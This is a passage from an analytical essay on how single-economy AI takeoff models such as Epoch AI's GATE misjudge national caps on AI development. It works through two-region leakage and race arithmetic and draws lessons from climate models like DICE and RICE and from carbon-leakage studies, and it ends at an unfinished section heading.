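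Once automation stops, the simulated economy would grow only as fast as its population, at 0.25% a year, because GATE holds all technology unrelated to AI constant. The actual world economy grew by about 3% a year before advanced AI, so comparing a permanently capped economy with an uncapped one in GATE exaggerates the cost of the cap, probably by a lot over several decades.

GATE also leaves out the possibility that developers under a cap would use the freed chips for research experiments and find algorithms that achieve more within the limit. Software research in GATE uses only money, so freeing chips from training doesn't speed it up. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review published by Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the paper doesn't seem to have a separate category for computation spent on research experiments. He thought that developers used more computation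 for research than for training or for running models for useful work.

### Why leakage cannot appear

GATE limits the planner's choices only by world totals. Training and running AI models together cannot use more than the world's stock of effective compute, and consumption and investment together cannot exceed gross world product. When a cap makes training impossible, resources move to another use within those totals, but they can't move to another place because the equations have no variable for location.

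If the compute used to run AI models increases under a cap on training runs, people are using chips differently under the same rule. This may look like leakage because activity lost in one use reappears in another, but GATE has no other jurisdiction for activity to move to.

A cap could also make chips cheaper. If it cuts a year's purchases from an amount equal to the existing stock to half that amount, the average cost of new computing power falls from 10 times to 3.75 times what it would be without bottlenecks. In GATE, the planner that obeys the cap gets this discount, but under a national cap some of it would go to developers in other countries.

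The planner also has no foreign rival. If it had one that slowed down, the planner might relax or try to take the lead, and either response would change the worldwide effect of a national cap.

Some of the data behind GATE differ by country or region. To choose a population growth rate, Epoch AI combined estimates for high-, middle- and low-income countries. Its figures for how long a chip factory takes to build range from 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. A company might decide where to build partly because of that difference, but in GATE the regional figures help set a single worldwide number.

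### The case for and against a single planner

Epoch AI's paper lists many limitations of GATE. The model omits other technology, shortages of training data, and market structure and strategic behaviour among AI firms. It also reduces every improvement in algorithms to a single number. In the model, workers whose tasks AI takes over either move to new tasks immediately or never work again.

Because GATE has no markets, it has no prices, wages or interest rates. Companies compare these when they decide where to build, so even a version of the model with several countries would need them to explain relocation.

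GATE has no separate countries, so any cap in it is global, but the paper's limitations section omits this. Regulation appears there only as a possible future addition, in the form of rules that would stop AI from taking over occupations such as lawyer or judge.

Neither of the two reviews that Epoch AI published mentions countries either. Ben Golub, an economist and one of the reviewers, called the planner "a totally reasonable place to start" but thought it restricted the policy questions GATE could address. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which he expected to be easy to add and potentially important for the timing of AI progress. He also doubted the R&D wedge's assumption that companies invest too little in AI research. AI can cause harm that developers don't pay for, and in a market where the winner takes most of the profit, companies may overinvest to be first.

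Golub's suggestions would improve GATE's treatment of taxes, and including harm would let it estimate the benefits of slowing down. Even with both changes, GATE would not be a model of national policy, because a tax on its planner's investment applies to the whole world.

Greenblatt's main objection was that GATE's assumptions about technology were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", meaning AI that works faster or better than people. He called these assumptions fatal. GATE's results at the 95th percentile were much less aggressive than his own median expectation. If he is right, a cap that held AI just below the level at which it speeds up research would delay progress by more than GATE's equations imply. He did think GATE improved on earlier models in how it represents AI revenue paying for more chip factories.

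Epoch AI defends the planner mainly as a way to avoid arbitrary assumptions. A modeller who replaced it with companies would have to decide how many there are, what they know about one another's plans and whether they can keep a discovery to themselves. Each decision could change the results, and there is little evidence to guide it. Golub added the standard economic argument that, apart from the spillovers from research, a market would reach the same solution as the planner, provided that people can trade everything that matters to them. The planner can therefore represent many companies and households as well as an imaginary dictator. Epoch AI claims less, suggesting only that its results may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets turn out to be competitive.

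A single planner also suits worldwide policies. A cap in GATE resembles a global treaty, under which there would be few places to move computing power to avoid the rules, so it would be right to leave leakage out of the model.

Having a single planner also keeps the calculation manageable, because the program only has to find the plan that gives the highest value of one goal. With two rivals, the best plan for each would depend on what the other does, so the program would have to find a pair of plans that neither rival wants to change. That is a harder problem. Even with one planner, Epoch AI warns that GATE can fail to find the best plan for some settings, and suggests changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result still appears.

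The argument that a planner can stand in for a market depends on everyone facing the same prices and limits, so it fails for a national rule. A cap or tax in one country makes training more expensive there than elsewhere, and companies respond to that difference.

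## The same rule in a model with two regions

The simplest model that can represent that difference has two regions: R, which adopts the rule, and F, the rest of the world, which doesn't. The rule's effect on the world's AI input depends on R's share of that input (*s*), the fraction by which the rule cuts R's input (*c*), and the leakage rate (ℓ). The input can be computing power, spending or research staff, as long as all three numbers refer to the same one.

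If world input without the rule is 1, R has *s* and F has 1 − *s*. The rule removes *s* × *c* from R, and a fraction ℓ of that loss reappears in F, so the world loses

world cut = s × c × (1 − ℓ)

Someone using a one-economy model enters the rule as a cut of *c* in the only economy there is, which makes the world cut *c* as well. The two answers agree only if *s* × (1 − ℓ) equals 1. Solving for ℓ gives the leakage rate that a one-economy model assumes:

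implied leakage rate = −(1 − s)/s

If R holds half of the world's input, the implied rate is −1, as in the earlier example of country A. If R holds 75%, the rate is −0.33, so F gives up 33 cents for every dollar that R loses. If R holds 5%, the rate is −19, and F gives up $19 for every dollar. The assumption is less believable when the regulating region is smaller.

### Cuts in the world total

The table shows how much world input falls when the rule cuts R's input by 40%, both for a region about as large in AI as the United States and for one about as large as the European Union. All figures are illustrative. The leakage rates of 0.3 and 0.7 are placeholders, though researchers have tried to measure such rates in climate policy and other fields.

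| Illustrative case | World cut if R holds 75% | World cut if R holds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One-economy model | 40% | 40% |
| Two regions, no leakage | 30% | 2% |
| Two regions, ℓ = 0.3 | 21% | 1.4% |
| Two regions, ℓ = 0.7 | 9% | 0.6% |

The one-economy model overstates the cut by a factor of 1/(s × (1 − ℓ)), which doesn't depend on the severity of the rule, *c*. For the large region, the factor rises from 1.3 with no leakage to 4.4 with a leakage rate of 0.7, so a good estimate of leakage is important. For the small region, the factor is 20 even with no leakage, so correcting for the region's share removes most of the error even if the leakage rate is unknown.

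High leakage rates are also easier to believe for small regions than for large ones, at least in the first few years. With a leakage rate of 0.7, the large region's rule moves 21% of the world's input into a region that had 25% of it, so F's input has to grow by 84%. The small region's rule moves 1.4% into a region that had 95%, an increase of about 1.5%. F could absorb the smaller amount with little change. To absorb the larger one, it would need new sites, electricity and staff, even if R's unwanted chips were available immediately.

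### From a cut to a delay

When an input grows quickly, a cut in its level sets the world back by only a short time. If input grows *g*-fold each year, a world that has lost a fraction *x* of it needs *d* years to grow back to where it would have been, where (1 − x) × g^d = 1. Taking logarithms,

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g)

With fivefold growth a year, the illustrative one-economy cut of 40% delays the world by about 3.8 months. If only the region with 75% of the input makes the cut, the delay is 2.7 months with no leakage, 1.8 months with a leakage rate of 0.3 and 0.7 months with a rate of 0.7. If only the region with 5% makes it, the delay is between one and five days across the same leakage rates.

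The formula assumes that the rule lowers the level of input once and that growth then continues at the old pace. A rule that lowers growth itself causes a delay that keeps getting longer. Suppose R, with 75% of world input, grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, while F continues at fivefold and nothing leaks. The world's delay is 1.2 months after one year and 5.2 months after five. In a one-economy model with fourfold growth everywhere, it would be 1.7 months after one year and 8.3 months after five.

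The difference between the models grows because F makes up a growing share of the total. After five years of this illustrative rule, R's share has fallen from 75% to about 50%. In the two-region model, the delay cannot exceed 10.3 months, which is how long F takes to grow from a quarter of the world's old level to all of it. In the one-economy model, the delay grows by about 1.7 months every year without limit.

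The formula also leaves out the feedback loops that make up most of a takeoff model. If AI does more of the research, a cut in computing power also cuts the research workforce. In the extreme case where AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips and both regions share every result, removing a fraction *x* of the chips multiplies the time to any later software milestone by 1/(1 − x). A milestone 12 months away then slips by 8 months if the cut is 40%, about 5 months if it is 30%, and about 1 month if it is 9%. These illustrative delays are roughly twice as long as those from the simple formula, and they grow with the distance to the milestone.

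While people still do most of the research, a cut in research spending takes effect slowly, because progress in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* depends on cumulative research. If annual research has long grown 20% a year, his rough figure for AI software, the cumulative total equals five years of work at the current rate. A 40% cut lasting one year would leave that total about 7% lower than otherwise. Using his estimate of how research turns into better algorithms, software would be about 9% less efficient. The efficiency loss would be about 7% for a 30% cut, which is the large region's effect on world research, and about 2% for a 9% cut. For chips, he expected a change in the growth of annual research to take more than ten years to have its full effect. A simulation that covers only the first year or two of a research rule will therefore make the rule look weaker than it is.

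### Which growth rate and which share

The fivefold growth rate reasonably matches growth in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold). The world's total computing power for AI has grown more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

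| Illustrative world cut | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at 3.3-fold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.8 months | 5.1 months | 6.7 months |
| 30% | 2.7 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |
| 21% | 1.8 months | 2.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 9% | 0.7 months | 0.9 months | 1.2 months |

Which column applies depends on what the rule cuts. The slower rates better suit a limit on all data centres, while the fivefold rate better suits a limit on the largest training runs, at least for now. Training runs have grown faster than the world's computing power partly because leading developers have used a growing share of it. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably goes to other users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing power faster than the world as a whole. If they come to hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more on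 total chip production, and a given cut will delay them longer.

The delay depends on the measure of growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better algorithms make effective compute grow faster still. Adding Davidson's 31% a year for software to fivefold growth in computation would shorten the illustrative delay from 3.8 months to 3.2.

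The shares of 75% and 5% are close to recent estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15%. Epoch AI found almost the same split that May. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, also puts the shares at less than 5% for the European Union and 5% for everyone else. These estimates are not independent, because MUFG relied on Epoch AI's data. The Federal Reserve (2026) also used that data, and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

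According to a newer count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production data, 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Using 72% instead of 75% would lower the illustrative world cut with no leakage from 30% to 29%, a small change compared with the uncertainty about leakage.

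The Chinese share is harder to estimate, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains and another from the resale market inside China, and the two overlapped substantially. This matters for F as well as R, because American export controls limit legal sales of advanced chips to China. Chips that a regulated American company gave up could therefore reach some parts of F much more easily than others. Chinese manufacturers could not make up the difference soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

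Shares also change over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share at about 20% at the start of 2019 and about 40% at the start of 2022, though the paper warns that the peak may be an artefact of patchy data. For 2031, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for other countries outside the United States, which leaves about 69% for the United States. If these forecasts are right, fixing *s* at its current value would be acceptable for a simulation of the next five years but a poor assumption for 2019–2025.

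The share also depends on whom the rule binds. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share located in the United States is close to that, but a rule for data centres there would miss those the companies own abroad, and a rule for American companies would miss foreign-owned data centres in the United States.

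A region can also hold a small share of one input and nearly all of another. Taiwan has a small part of the world's AI computing power, but according to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If Taiwan cut TSMC's production of AI chips by 40%, the relevant share would be Taiwan's share of chip manufacturing, which is close to 100%. Other manufacturers could replace little of the loss within a year or two, so world production of AI chips would fall by close to 40%, and the one-economy model would be nearly right.

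### The frontier as a race

Total input is a poor guide to when the first developer anywhere will reach some level of capability, such as AI that can do all AI research, because that date depends on the fastest developer. Suppose, for illustration, that R's leading developer needs 18 months to reach the level and F's needs 24. If R's government then orders a 12-month pause, R's developer reaches the level in month 30 instead.

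| What happens to F | F arrives | First arrival anywhere | Delay to the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| F pauses too, as in a one-economy model | Month 36 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| F keeps its pace | Month 24 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| F speeds up by 25% because inputs move there | Month 19.2 | Month 19.2 | 1.2 months |
| F slows by 20% without R's results | Month 30 | Month 30 | 12 months |

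If F's pace does not change, the delay cannot exceed R's lead of six months, just as a rival one year behind limited the delay in the earlier example. Extending the pause to five years would put R further behind without adding to the delay.

R's lead is therefore the most important number in the race, but it is hard to measure. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3 is the best model on tests of cyber capabilities among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That gap is close to the six months in the example, but it compares open-weight and closed models only on cyber skills, and developers in the same country release both kinds. It also doesn't show how fast a follower would move if the leader stopped.

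In the last row of the table, F depends so much on R's published research and released models that it slows by 20% and arrives at month 30, the same time as R. The one-economy model also gives a delay of 12 months, but the agreement is a coincidence. An 18-month pause would still delay the first arrival by only 12 months in this case, but by 18 months in the one-economy model.

The table assumes that F speeds up or slows down as soon as the pause starts and keeps the new speed after it ends. If the extra inputs instead return to R when the pause ends, F does 15 months of work in the first 12 months and needs 9 more months, so it arrives at month 21, a delay of 3 months instead of 1.2. If F slows by 20% only during the pause, it arrives at month 26.4, a delay of 8.4 months instead of 12.

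A leakage rate can produce the 25% speed-up. Suppose R has 75% of the world's input, the pause cuts that by only 40% because other AI work continues, and a third of the loss reappears in F. F's input then rises by 40%. Research speeds up by less than that, because people working at once duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson's rough guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that useful research input grows as the two-thirds power of the amount spent, which would make F about 25% faster.

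By the same arithmetic, a leakage rate of about 0.45 would make F a third faster, so it would finish at month 18, exactly when R would have finished without the rule. World input would still be about 16% lower than without the rule. At a higher leakage rate, the pause would bring the first arrival forward in this illustrative race, but a government that measured only world input would conclude that its pause was slowing AI down. The result assumes that F receives the inputs immediately and uses them as well as R did, so the threshold for a real pause is probably higher than 0.45.

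When the pausing region is not close to the lead, the effect is even smaller in the race than in the world total. If R needs 36 months and F needs 18, a 12-month pause in R doesn't change the date of the first arrival. The pause could still have some effect if F uses R's research. If losing R's results slowed F by 2%, the first arrival would come about 11 days later.

### Pooled research without any rule

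Combining all research into one economy changes a forecast even if no government does anything. Davidson guessed that the world spends about 20 times as much on AI software research as DeepMind did. The Full Takeoff Model treats all of that research as shared, including results that companies keep secret.

Suppose R has done 75% of the research so far and F has done 25%. If neither had ever learned anything from the other, Davidson's estimate of r = 1.25 would give R algorithms about 70% as efficient as the pooled model does, and F algorithms about 18% as efficient. If half of each region's results reached the other, the figures would be about 85% and 56%. These gaps would distort a forecast less than their size suggests, because Davidson estimated *r* from growth rates. If secrecy stayed constant, each region's software would grow at the same rate as in the pooled model, and the starting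 value would mostly account for the error in the level. But if developers publish less than they used to, a pooled model will overstate progress from the time of that change.

A model with one research workforce also can't represent how much work the two regions duplicate. If they hire researchers separately, work on the same problems and keep their answers to themselves, F's work adds nothing to the frontier. With the two-thirds power, useful research would then be about 83% of what the pooled model assumes. If they worked on entirely different problems and published everything, it would be about 122%, because researchers in one region would no longer duplicate work done in the other. Any pair of countries probably falls somewhere in between.

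A similar distortion affects training runs. Davidson caps the largest run at the equivalent of 30% of the world's chips for four months, regardless of who owns the chips. A region with a quarter of the chips would need all of them for almost five months to match that, and a region with 5% would need all of its chips for two years. Developers can get around this by renting chips abroad, but only if foreign owners and governments allow it.

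This limit also means that fast growth ends at different times in the two regions. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year while computing power grows 2.5-fold, so the share of chips used by the largest run doubles every year until it reaches a ceiling. If each region can use only its own chips, a region with 75% of them reaches the ceiling about five months earlier than the pooled model does, and a region with 25% reaches it two years earlier. A one-economy forecast would therefore predict fast growth in training runs for too long, even in the leading region.

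The speed of AI-driven research has the same problem. If a takeoff model shows the world's AI researchers doubling software efficiency in one month, a region running a quarter of them would need four months to do the same work alone. Using a worldwide total therefore overstates the speed of this feedback loop for any developer that keeps its best algorithms to itself.

These errors appear in simulations both with and without the rule, but they cancel out in a comparison only if the rule leaves the sharing of results and computing power unchanged. A pause in R would leave F with less research to learn from, and so would a rule that made R's developers more secretive, even if it cut no inputs.

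## Climate models with one world and with many regions

Climate economists faced the same problem in the 1990s. William Nordhaus of Yale University had built DICE, a growth model of a single world economy whose carbon dioxide emissions cause warming, which in turn reduces output. DICE calculates the best policy for the world as a whole, as GATE does with its single planner. But national governments decide climate policy, and Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, wrote that ignoring this was perhaps the central shortcoming of global models. They divided DICE into regions to make a new model, RICE.

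### Acting alone and acting together

RICE has ten regions. The United States, Japan, China, the European Union and the former Soviet Union each act as a single decision-maker. The other five regions range from India alone to a group of 137 small countries. Each region has its own population, capital, technology, emissions, costs of cutting emissions and damage from warming. Emissions from all regions add up in one shared atmosphere.

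If 38 countries acted as one, they would cut emissions more than if each government acted separately, because they would count the benefits to the whole group. Nordhaus and Yang therefore counted only 1/38 of those benefits when they calculated the group's cuts.

They compared a world without climate policy to two others. In the cooperative case, all regions cut emissions in the way that is most efficient for the world. In the noncooperative case, each region chooses the cuts that are best for itself and takes everyone else's as given. To find this outcome, the program optimises one region's policy while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next region, and repeats the cycle until no region's policy changes. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

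| Result | DICE | RICE, regions cooperate | RICE, regions act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax in 2000, per ton of carbon | $5.94 | $6.19 | $0.24 (average) |
| Cut in world emissions in 2000 | – | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Warming avoided by 2100 | – | 0.22°C | 0.09°C |
| Net benefit, discounted to 1990 | $271 billion | $344 billion | $43 billion |

Dividing the world into regions barely changed the recommended tax when the regions cooperated. The larger net benefit in cooperative RICE comes from its faster economic growth. When the regions decided separately, the tax was 96% lower and the reduction in emissions was about three-quarters smaller. A one-region model is therefore a model of cooperation, whether or not its builder intended it to be.

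Large regions do more on their own because they keep more of the benefit. Acting alone, the European Union would set a tax of $0.86 a ton and the United States $0.65, while India would choose $0.10 and the smallest countries $0.01. Nordhaus and Yang added that the total effort would shrink further if China broke up or if the United States left environmental policy to its states.

Cooperation is also not best for every region. The United States gains $2.9 billion when all regions act alone and only $0.8 billion when they cooperate, because cooperation would require it to make large cuts early and its share of the world economy is falling. DICE could not have shown this, and a one-economy model of AI has the same limitation. The leading country might refuse the policy that is best for the model's single economy.

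Dividing the world into regions also changed the forecast of emissions without any policy. RICE projected emissions of 38 billion tons of carbon in 2100, against 21 billion in DICE, partly because a growing share of output came from regions that emit a lot for each dollar they produce.

RICE is of little use for studying leakage, however. Each region has one production function, and emissions are a fraction of its output, so the model has no fuel whose price could fall and no steel industry that could move abroad. Economists studied those effects with a different kind of model.

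### Estimates of carbon leakage

Carbon leaks mainly through cheaper fuel abroad and through heavy industries such as steel, cement and aluminium, which lose customers to foreign competitors or build new plants abroad. The spread of cleaner technology reduces leakage.

Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012) measured leakage through fuel prices and heavy industry in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*. They did this for the Energy Modeling Forum, where teams of modellers run the same scenarios on the same data. The teams used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate many markets in every region and find the prices at which supply equals demand in all of them. In the basic scenario, a coalition of developed countries cut its emissions enough to reduce the world total by 10%. The leakage rate ranged from 5% to 19% across the models, with a mean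 of 12%.

Because the scenario fixes the world total, the coalition has to make larger cuts to offset leakage. To reduce world emissions by 10%, it has to cut its own emissions by 11.4% of the world total if the leakage rate is 12%, and by 12.3% if the rate is 19%.

The teams then added a border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon that went into their goods and refunds carbon costs to exporters. The mean leakage rate fell to 8%, and production in the coalition's heavy industries fell by 1% instead of 2.8%. But the adjustment reduced the worldwide cost of the emissions cut by only 7.7% on average. It mainly moved that cost to countries outside the coalition, whose output losses had been a third of the coalition's and became about equal to them.

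Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates of the leakage rate from 25 studies. Without a border adjustment, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, and none was negative. With an adjustment, the mean was 6%. After allowing for other differences between the studies, they concluded that an adjustment lowers the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points. These findings support the Energy Modeling Forum's results but are only partly independent of them, because 14 of the 25 studies come from the journal issue that published those results, and most of the models use the same world trade database.

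An economy's average leakage rate can also be much lower than the rate in its most mobile industries. *Policy Insights from the EMF 32 Study on U.S. Carbon Tax Scenarios* gives leakage rates of 8% and 19% in two models of a carbon tax that only the United States adopts. For energy-intensive industries alone, *The Impact of Carbon Taxation and Revenue Recycling on U.S. Industries* describes a simulation in which American emissions fall by 23 million tons and foreign emissions rise by 9 million, a leakage rate of about 40%. Similarly, leakage could be modest for AI computing as a whole but much higher for large training runs, which developers can carry out far from their customers.

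The models also disagree about how a policy's strictness affects leakage. Branger and Quirion cite two studies of emissions cuts in Europe. When Europe cuts its emissions by 10%, 32% of the cut leaks in the first study and 15% in the second. When it cuts them by 30%, the rate falls to 27% in the first study and rises to 21% in the second. The two-region arithmetic used a single leakage rate for mild and strict rules, and these results don't settle whether the rate should rise or fall as rules get stricter.

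All of these numbers come from simulations. Branger and Quirion reviewed studies of real carbon prices, and none had found evidence of leakage. The models may exaggerate leakage, but the studies would also have found no evidence of it if carbon prices were low, if heavy industry received free emission permits, or if they ended before companies had chosen sites for their next factories.

Trade statistics can't easily resolve this. *Tracing two decades of carbon emissions using a network approach* found that the emissions embodied in trade among G20 countries grew over 21 years, even as individual exchanges became less carbon-intensive. Its data were too aggregated to give a leakage rate. Leakage would increase trade in carbon-heavy goods, but so would growing demand.

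The most prominent border adjustment is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a levy on imports such as steel and cement. *The carbon border adjustment mechanism is inefficient in addressing carbon leakage* (Sun, Mi and colleagues, 2023) simulated the levy before it took effect and found that it would reduce leakage by 19% and burden developing countries too heavily. In the Energy Modeling Forum's scenario, the reduction was about a third. Both figures are forecasts, and the levy has little leakage to prevent if actual leakage is as small as the early studies of real carbon prices suggest.

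### What a model with regions needs

To model activity moving between regions, a modeller has to decide how easily buyers switch suppliers. If steel were the same everywhere and cost nothing to ship, every buyer would choose the cheapest producer, and a small tax could wipe out a country's industry. Most trade models avoid this by treating domestic and foreign versions of a product as imperfect substitutes. The Armington elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between them. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, using high instead of low values of this elasticity raised the estimated leakage rate by about 3.4 percentage points. The values used were missing from most of the studies.

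Capital flows between regions need limits as well. Nordhaus and Yang assumed that capital would move between regions until it earned the same return everywhere, and their first calculation produced unrealistically large flows. They then capped each region's net foreign assets and its annual deficit with other countries at 10% of its output. The caps barely changed their results. Such caps would probably matter more in a model of AI, where the expected returns are much higher and a few countries could attract most of the world's investment.

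Dividing the world into regions raises another problem, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A planner who counted everyone equally would move a lot of money from rich countries to poor ones, and those transfers would far outweigh the effects of climate policy. Nordhaus and Yang prevented this by weighting the regions so that the existing distribution of income stays in place. With their welfare function, a person's weight is proportional to their consumption, so at 1990 incomes a person in China would have counted for roughly a fiftieth as much as a person in the United States. They presented this as a realistic starting point, not a defence of the distribution. The choice of weights doesn't arise in GATE, which has a single representative household, but it would in a version with two regions.

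The economists Warwick McKibbin and Peter Wilcoxen developed G-Cubed, a model with trade, capital flows and several industries in each region. It separates financial capital, which investors can quickly move to another country, from physical capital such as factories, which stay where they are and take time and money to build. A carbon price in one region therefore affects exchange rates and investment before it affects where companies produce. The same distinction would be useful for modelling AI, since an investor can fund a foreign data centre long before anyone could relocate an existing one.

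The G-Cubed study in Branger and Quirion's collection found that border adjustment reduced the leakage rate by more than 30 percentage points and made it negative, while most studies found reductions of 1 to 15 points. The choice of model can therefore affect the result more than the details of the policy do.

Adding regions also makes a model slower and harder to check. According to the NBER's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, small models allow a full comparison of costs and benefits, while large ones offer detail but are less transparent and can't support a full analysis of uncertainty. RICE took about six hours to solve on a personal computer of its time. Davidson's 10,000 simulations would be much harder to run with many regions, each with its own parameters.

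### Multi-country models of AI

Economists have also built multi-country models of AI, mostly to find out which countries will gain the most from using it. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Monetary Fund's GIMF model, which divides the world into seven regions. Each region has a sector for goods and services that don't cross borders, one for those that do, and a third for tradable industries especially exposed to AI, such as computers, pharmaceuticals and finance. The model tracks trade between every pair of regions, along with investment, exchange rates and government budgets.

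AI itself comes from outside the model, as a gain in productivity that the modellers calculate for each region:

productivity gain = gain in a benchmark country × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could strongly affect. Preparedness is an index of how ready a country is to adopt AI. Access is 1 if a region can get the necessary chips, data and models. In a pessimistic scenario, Cerutti and colleagues set it to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. In the main scenarios, world output is 1.3% to almost 4% higher after ten years. The United States gains the most, 1.9% to 5.6%.

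Regulation enters the model only through the preparedness index, where "regulation and ethics" is one of four equally weighted components. The highest-scoring region has an index of 0.77. If its score for regulation and ethics fell by 0.2, its index would fall by 0.05 and its productivity gain by about 6.5%. But effective and adaptable legal frameworks score higher, so a new rule could just as well raise the score. The model cannot represent a cap on training runs or a moratorium.

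It also rules out most leakage of AI development. One region's productivity gain doesn't depend on another's, so a slowdown in the United States wouldn't speed up AI in China or deprive China of American research. GIMF has no foreign ownership either, so an American company can't respond to a rule by building its own data centre abroad. The access parameter comes closest to a national policy because it could represent one country's export controls on another, but it has no direct effect on AI in the country that imposes them.

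The model's trade elasticities raise a related problem. If domestic products become 10% more expensive than imports, buyers of most goods raise the ratio of imports to domestic purchases by about 15%. For inputs in the AI-intensive sector, the ratio rises by only about 6%, because Cerutti and colleagues assumed that firms there depend on particular suppliers. This may be reasonable for specialised components, but a customer who can replace one AI model with another by changing a few lines of code would switch much more readily. A regional model of AI developers would therefore show more leakage.

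Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, represented regulation more directly. They estimated that AI would raise productivity in Europe by around 1% over five years. Rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce that gain by more than 30% if they halved exposure to AI in the tasks, occupations and sectors they cover. The halving is an assumption, so the result does not show that the rules have an effect this large. The method adds up savings on tasks within each country, so it cannot show whether gains lost in Europe would reappear elsewhere. It also concerns companies that use AI, and a bank that adopts a chatbot late, for example, has little effect on the frontier.

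Other studies are similar in this respect. In *AI meets trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues used a model with many countries and industries to estimate that AI will raise annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. They varied how quickly countries adopt AI and how capable it becomes. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 56 economies and uses the IMF's preparedness index, so regulation has the same small role in that study.

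Simulating a national rule on AI developers would require a model that has separate countries and also explains how AI advances. Takeoff models have no countries, and the multi-country models take the advance of AI as given.

### Where carbon is a good guide to AI and where it isn't

Computing power resembles fuel in one important way, because less demand in one country leaves more for others. How much more depends on producers. Suppose a region that makes up a share *s* of world purchases cuts them by a fixed amount, and the price falls. If each 1% fall in price makes other buyers purchase δ% more and producers supply σ% less, then

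leakage rate through prices = δ(1 − s) / (σ + δ(1 − s))

The table shows the result when δ is 1.

| Response of supply (σ) | Region with 75% of purchases | Region with 5% of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Larger regulating regions have lower leakage rates, which agrees with the climate models. Branger and Quirion's estimates imply that the leakage rate would fall by about 7 percentage points if regulation expanded from Europe, with 15% of world emissions, to a group of countries with 71%.

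How supply responds matters even more. Until chip manufacturers can change their production plans, they can do little except sell the same chips to someone else, so leakage of computing power could start close to 100% and fall later. The climate estimates of 5% to 25% are probably too low for this early period, although American export controls would stop some foreign buyers from legally buying the spare chips.

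The comparison with carbon is weaker for the consequences of leakage. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so if 14% of a cut leaks, the climate still gets 86% of the benefit. AI capabilities don't add up across regions in this way. As in the race between two regions, inputs that leak can help a close rival reach the next level of capability sooner, even while total world inputs fall.

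If Europe burns less coal this year, the atmosphere will contain less carbon for a long time, whatever happens in India. But a country that delays building a dangerous AI system is safer only until someone else builds one.

A regional AI model would also have to treat knowledge differently from a climate model. In RICE, each region's technology improves at a rate that Nordhaus and Yang set in advance, and poorer regions partly catch up by adopting existing technology. Climate policy doesn't change those rates. That is tolerable in a model of emissions, where technology is mostly background to policy. But an AI rule might restrict research itself, and foreign developers build on the results of that research. A regional takeoff model would need a separate parameter for how much each region learns from the others, and that parameter would have to change when one region stops publishing.

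Governments also have different motives in AI policy than in climate policy. In RICE, every region benefits when others cut emissions, and even when each region sets its own policy without cooperating, all are better off than with no policy. If governments respond to a rival's pause in AI development with subsidies, everyone could end up worse off than with no policy.

Leakage estimates usually leave such reactions out. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* defines carbon leakage on the assumption that policies elsewhere stay the same, though it acknowledges that one region's policy may inspire others. Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford (2011), in *The Strategic Value of Embodied Carbon Tariffs*, examined whether tariffs on the carbon in imports could persuade unregulated countries to adopt controls. They used a general equilibrium model to calculate what each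 country would gain or lose from its choices in a policy game. The same method could work for AI, but the modeller would have to estimate what a country gains by reaching advanced AI first, which is much harder to quantify than the cost of a tariff.

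## European data protection law, R&D tax credits and the movement of investment

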